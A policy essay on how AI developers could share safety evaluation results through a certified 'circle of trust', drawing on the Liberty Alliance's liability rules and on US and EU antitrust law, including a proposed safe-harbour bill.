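Small developers would need a way to take part that did not depend on the founders' goodwill. The Frontier Model Forum has no start-up members, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026). Liberty let providers be certified without joining the non-profit company behind the scheme, and AI developers could do the same. They might also have to scale fees to company size, since few start-ups could afford a $1 million audit.

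Delaware law governed Liberty's business rules, and a French or Korean company might not want it to govern a dispute with an American rival. Chinese developers would probably find it hardest to join, because American companies accuse some of them of copying models. Chinese developers could still publish records for outside assessors to check, without receiving other members' confidential material.

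Alder and Birch might not need a new organisation. The Kantara draft includes a later model in which companies keep their ordinary business contracts and add one term requiring the identity provider to obtain and maintain outside accreditation. Alder already has a contract to supply Birch, and shared results save the most work between companies like these. They could add the term to that contract now if they could find a suitable accreditation scheme.

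### What Liberty offered a relying party that lost money

The assurance framework's terms mostly favoured the identity provider. An airline that had not checked a credential's issuer and validity could not recover its losses, because its reliance on the credential did not count as reasonable. An airline that had no agreement with the provider relied on the credential at its own risk.

Even a careful airline with a contract could claim only if the provider had caused the loss by materially breaking the rules. A provider that had followed the rules owed nothing, even if it had vouched for the wrong person. It also owed nothing if it had identified the right person but the airline had let her do something she shouldn't have.

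The provider could offer either no compensation for mistakes or an amount agreed with the relying party. It had to disclose which it offered, but the choice did not depend on the assurance level, so even a Level 4 credential could come with no compensation.

Suppose Birch spends $2 million compensating customers for stolen passwords, and its circle has copied Liberty's terms. The circle also treats reliance as reasonable only under the conditions stated in the record.

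| Situation | What Birch could recover from Alder |
|---|---|
| Birch read the record but had no agreement with Alder about relying on it. | Nothing |
| They had an agreement, but Birch had given the model email, which the record did not cover. | Nothing |
| They had an agreement, and Alder followed every rule but its grader missed encoded passwords. | Nothing |
| Alder hid a failed test, and the agreement provided for up to $1 million. | Up to $1 million |
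| Alder hid a failed test, and the agreement provided for no compensation. | Nothing under the circle's terms, though a court might still find fraud |

Birch would therefore probably bear the whole loss from Alder's faulty grader. Alder had made an honest mistake and had even tested the program with 50 planted leaks.

The circle could still punish a member that broke the rules. Liberty's board could issue a private or public warning, order a provider to revoke credentials, charge fees that rose until the provider complied, suspend it or expel it. A member normally had time to correct the problem first, but the expert group could suspend it without notice to protect others. These sanctions would not compensate Birch. Members might also be reluctant to expel a developer whose models most of them used, since they would lose access to the results they needed most.

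A stricter rule would make Alder pay for honest mistakes too. In the earlier example, a model that passed Alder's test still had about a 2.3% chance of being dangerous. If a dangerous model would cost each developer relying on the result $50 million, Alder would expect to pay about $1.1 million per developer, or $5.7 million for five. If the model did prove dangerous, all five would claim at once, for a total of $250 million. Alder would probably charge for this risk or stop sharing its results, and Birch could run its own test for $500,000. A capped payment for careless mistakes seems more workable, because it would give Alder a reason to check its grader without making it insure everyone else's products.

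### When members gain from joining

Moore and Landau (2012), in *Economic Tussles in Federated Identity Management*, identified four conflicts over federated login: who collects data about users' activity, who sets the rules for authentication, who pays when something goes wrong, and who gains or loses when systems connect. Many people blamed the slow spread of federated login on unclear liability, which is only one of these conflicts.

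*FIM and its discontents* (2012) reproduces an earlier paper's conclusion that every party must gain or at least one will have no reason to take part. The earlier paper argued that Liberty's early protocols did not spread across the open internet because they offered individuals too little. InCommon's login federation, by contrast, gave its users clear benefits and grew quickly, though some of them may have had no alternative. The argument rests on a handful of cases, but it fits what happened to InCommon's certificates, which required a great deal of work from universities and brought them almost nothing.

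Moore and Landau also distinguished among kinds of loss. Members can manage without clear liability rules if little is at stake, but the rules are essential if losses are large and easy to measure, as with payment cards. If losses are large and poorly understood, Moore and Landau suspected that clear rules might be impossible. AI developers could probably agree on who pays for leaked passwords, because they can count the passwords and estimate the damage. They would have much more trouble agreeing on who pays when a model helps someone make a weapon, so a circle might limit compensation to measurable harms at first.

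In one of the less successful systems, American police agencies welcomed access to one another's intelligence, but the agencies holding it saw outside access as a threat. Alder would similarly rather read its rivals' evaluation records than publish its own. The circle could require members to issue records before they could read any, but this would exclude Birch if it had no comparable model to test. Birch could pay a fee instead, which would help fund the tests.

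Early members would also gain the least. Jisc's *How to Succeed in Federated Identity Management* (2012) describes federation as a two-sided market, in which each side benefits as the other grows. If Birch bought models from five developers, it would save little from a circle with two issuing developers.

### Which exchanges competition law makes risky

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements in restraint of trade. Courts normally treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Greater safety may not count as a benefit to competition.

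Felstead applies these rules to proposals for pausing AI development after a failed test. A developer that pauses alone runs little risk, but a contract between rivals to pause together could look like an illegal restriction of output. A shared auditor would help somewhat, because an outsider would apply objective tests, but one company's failure would still stop another's work. A circle of trust should therefore let each member decide for itself whether to release a model, since telling Birch that Alder's model failed is much safer than agreeing that both companies will stop.

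The table ranks some likely exchanges. The ratings are rough, since no court appears to have ruled on an exchange of AI safety results.

| What members share or agree | Likely risk | A safer arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Results for a released model | Fairly low | Offer the same record to every member on the same terms. |
| Results for an unreleased model | Higher, because they may reveal a rival's abilities and launch plans | Let an assessor hold the record until release. |
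| The cost of testing or planned prices | High | Report hours of work and leave out money. |
| A joint refusal to use non-members' models | High | Let each member choose its own suppliers. |
| A joint delay in releasing models | Very high | Let each member decide alone, or follow a legal requirement. |

Leaving out sensitive fields would solve only part of the problem. Birch needs to know how much effort Alder put into elicitation, but a full account of staff and computing power would let a rival estimate Alder's costs. Alder could instead report the hours of work and the number of attempts, which would give Birch most of what it needs.

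An intermediary could collect the records, remove sensitive details and control who sees the rest. The Frontier Model Forum does something similar when its members exchange warnings. But its executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" when discussing how to detect distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model. Just Security reports that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it.

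The intermediary could also publish only combined results, for example that three of ten models failed a test. This would help members design better tests, but Birch would not learn whether Alder's model was among the three. In a very small circle, the totals might not protect confidentiality either. If one of two models failed and Birch's passed, Birch would know whose had failed.

### Whether a safe harbour exists

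The United States does not appear to have a safe harbour (a rule that protects conduct meeting stated conditions) for exchanging AI safety results. In late 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. ProMarket reports that they opened an inquiry into new ones in February 2026.

Developers can ask either agency for an opinion on a planned collaboration. Just Security objects that this often takes months, which is too slow when researchers find an urgent flaw. It also argues that an existing law that gives some protection to joint research will rarely help, because it suits formal contracts better than quick exchanges between researchers. Both objections are weaker for a circle of trust, because its members would need formal contracts anyway and could wait for an opinion before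 they started. Felstead also suggests that a shared auditor might qualify as a standards body, which would ensure that courts used the rule of reason.

Supporters of a new law cite cybersecurity as a precedent. In 2014 the two agencies said that antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats, and Congress protected such sharing by law the following year. In July 2026 four members of Congress proposed similar protection for AI. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would protect companies that exchange information in good faith to evaluate or test for certain risks, including weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of control over an AI system.

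The bill would only partly suit a circle of trust. A company claiming protection would have to prove that it acted for the "exclusive purpose" of addressing a listed risk, with no more than an insubstantial part of its conduct serving any other aim. A circle that advertised lower testing costs might struggle to show this. Alder's password test would probably fall outside the list unless the leaks threatened something like critical infrastructure. The bill's information-sharing provision would not permit boycotts or exchanges of price and cost information, and companies that wanted to jointly delay models would have to notify the Justice Department first.

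In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in a defence bill earlier in the year, but the exemption does not appear to have become law. The Trump administration has called AI companies' request for a broader exemption "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

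In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust specialists surveyed opposed a formal exemption but thought official guidance would help. They were asked about slowing the release of new abilities, which carries much more antitrust risk than sharing a test result. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller describes several existing routes for joint safety work and argues that developers already have more room for it than is often assumed in the debate.

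It is hard to tell how much antitrust law holds developers back. A Just Security article calls it a central obstacle, but the article was written by people who helped develop the proposal behind the bill, and it acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also discourage cooperation. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a suggestion that antitrust doubts may limit joint tests of unreleased models, but developers already have commercial reasons to keep those models from rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic still published tests of each other's released models in 2025 without a special exemption.

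Official guidance would not remove the risk of private lawsuits. *The Buist lawsuit* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a commentary written by ChatGPT, describes a private lawsuit filed in September 2026 against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow development. Even a weak case could make company lawyers more cautious about sharing results.

The EU exempts some joint research and development from its competition rules. According to the 2023 regulation, which Felstead quotes, the benefits are likely to be greatest when partners contribute complementary skills or assets. Two developers that designed a test together might qualify, but Birch does no joint research when it only accepts Alder's finished result. There appears to be no EU exemption specifically for AI safety results.

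### Trade secrets and dangerous test material

A contract would also have to control what Birch did with Alder's record. The proposed American law would require companies that receive information to limit its use for other purposes. Birch could restrict access to a small safety team whose members did not train models, set prices or plan releases. The contract could bar the team from using Alder's test questions for training and require a log of everyone who opened the record.

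Contractors need the same restrictions. Under Liberty's rules, a member that used an outside company to process its transactions had to take responsibility for that company's compliance or have it sign the rules. Birch could do the same with consultants and with any outside AI service that summarised the record, because the circle's controls might not otherwise cover a copy sent to such a service.

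Compensation is a poor remedy for some leaks. Alder could put a price on a stolen prompting method, but no payment would make leaked instructions for making a pathogen secret again. For material this dangerous, Birch should receive only the assessor's conclusion and the number and type of tests that support it.

Confidentiality should have limits, however. If Birch's team learned from Alder's record that a model was putting customers at risk, a contract requiring Alder's permission before any warning could delay help for the people affected. The circle could let members warn customers and regulators immediately, as long as they left out details that would help an attacker.

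### Whom the rules would protect

Common rules could raise standards for developers that now test little. If Birch and other customers accepted only records that met the circle's criteria, a supplier that refused to describe its elicitation might lose sales. Customers could also avoid duplicate tests and spend the savings on looking for dangers that nobody had examined.

Liberty's terms protected a provider that followed the rules, even when it was wrong. If AI developers wrote their own rules on the same basis, an easy test would save them money and protect them from claims when it missed something. Moore and Landau saw a similar conflict over logins, where identity providers competing for users preferred easy checks and service providers often wanted stricter ones. Developers that rely on the test results bear the losses, so they should have a large share of the votes on test standards.

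The rules could also keep competitors out. One respondent in the Chamber's poll warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. A start-up might invent a better test than the circle's and still lose customers because it lacked a certificate. Excluding competitors would be harder if the circle published its criteria, certified non-members and accepted any method that performed at least as well as its own.

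The circle could also withdraw protection from a developer that knew its test was weak. Alder would then owe nothing for missing encoded passwords that it had not thought to look for. But if one of its engineers had pointed out the gap before the test and Alder had gone ahead anyway, it could not defend itself by showing that it had followed the rules.
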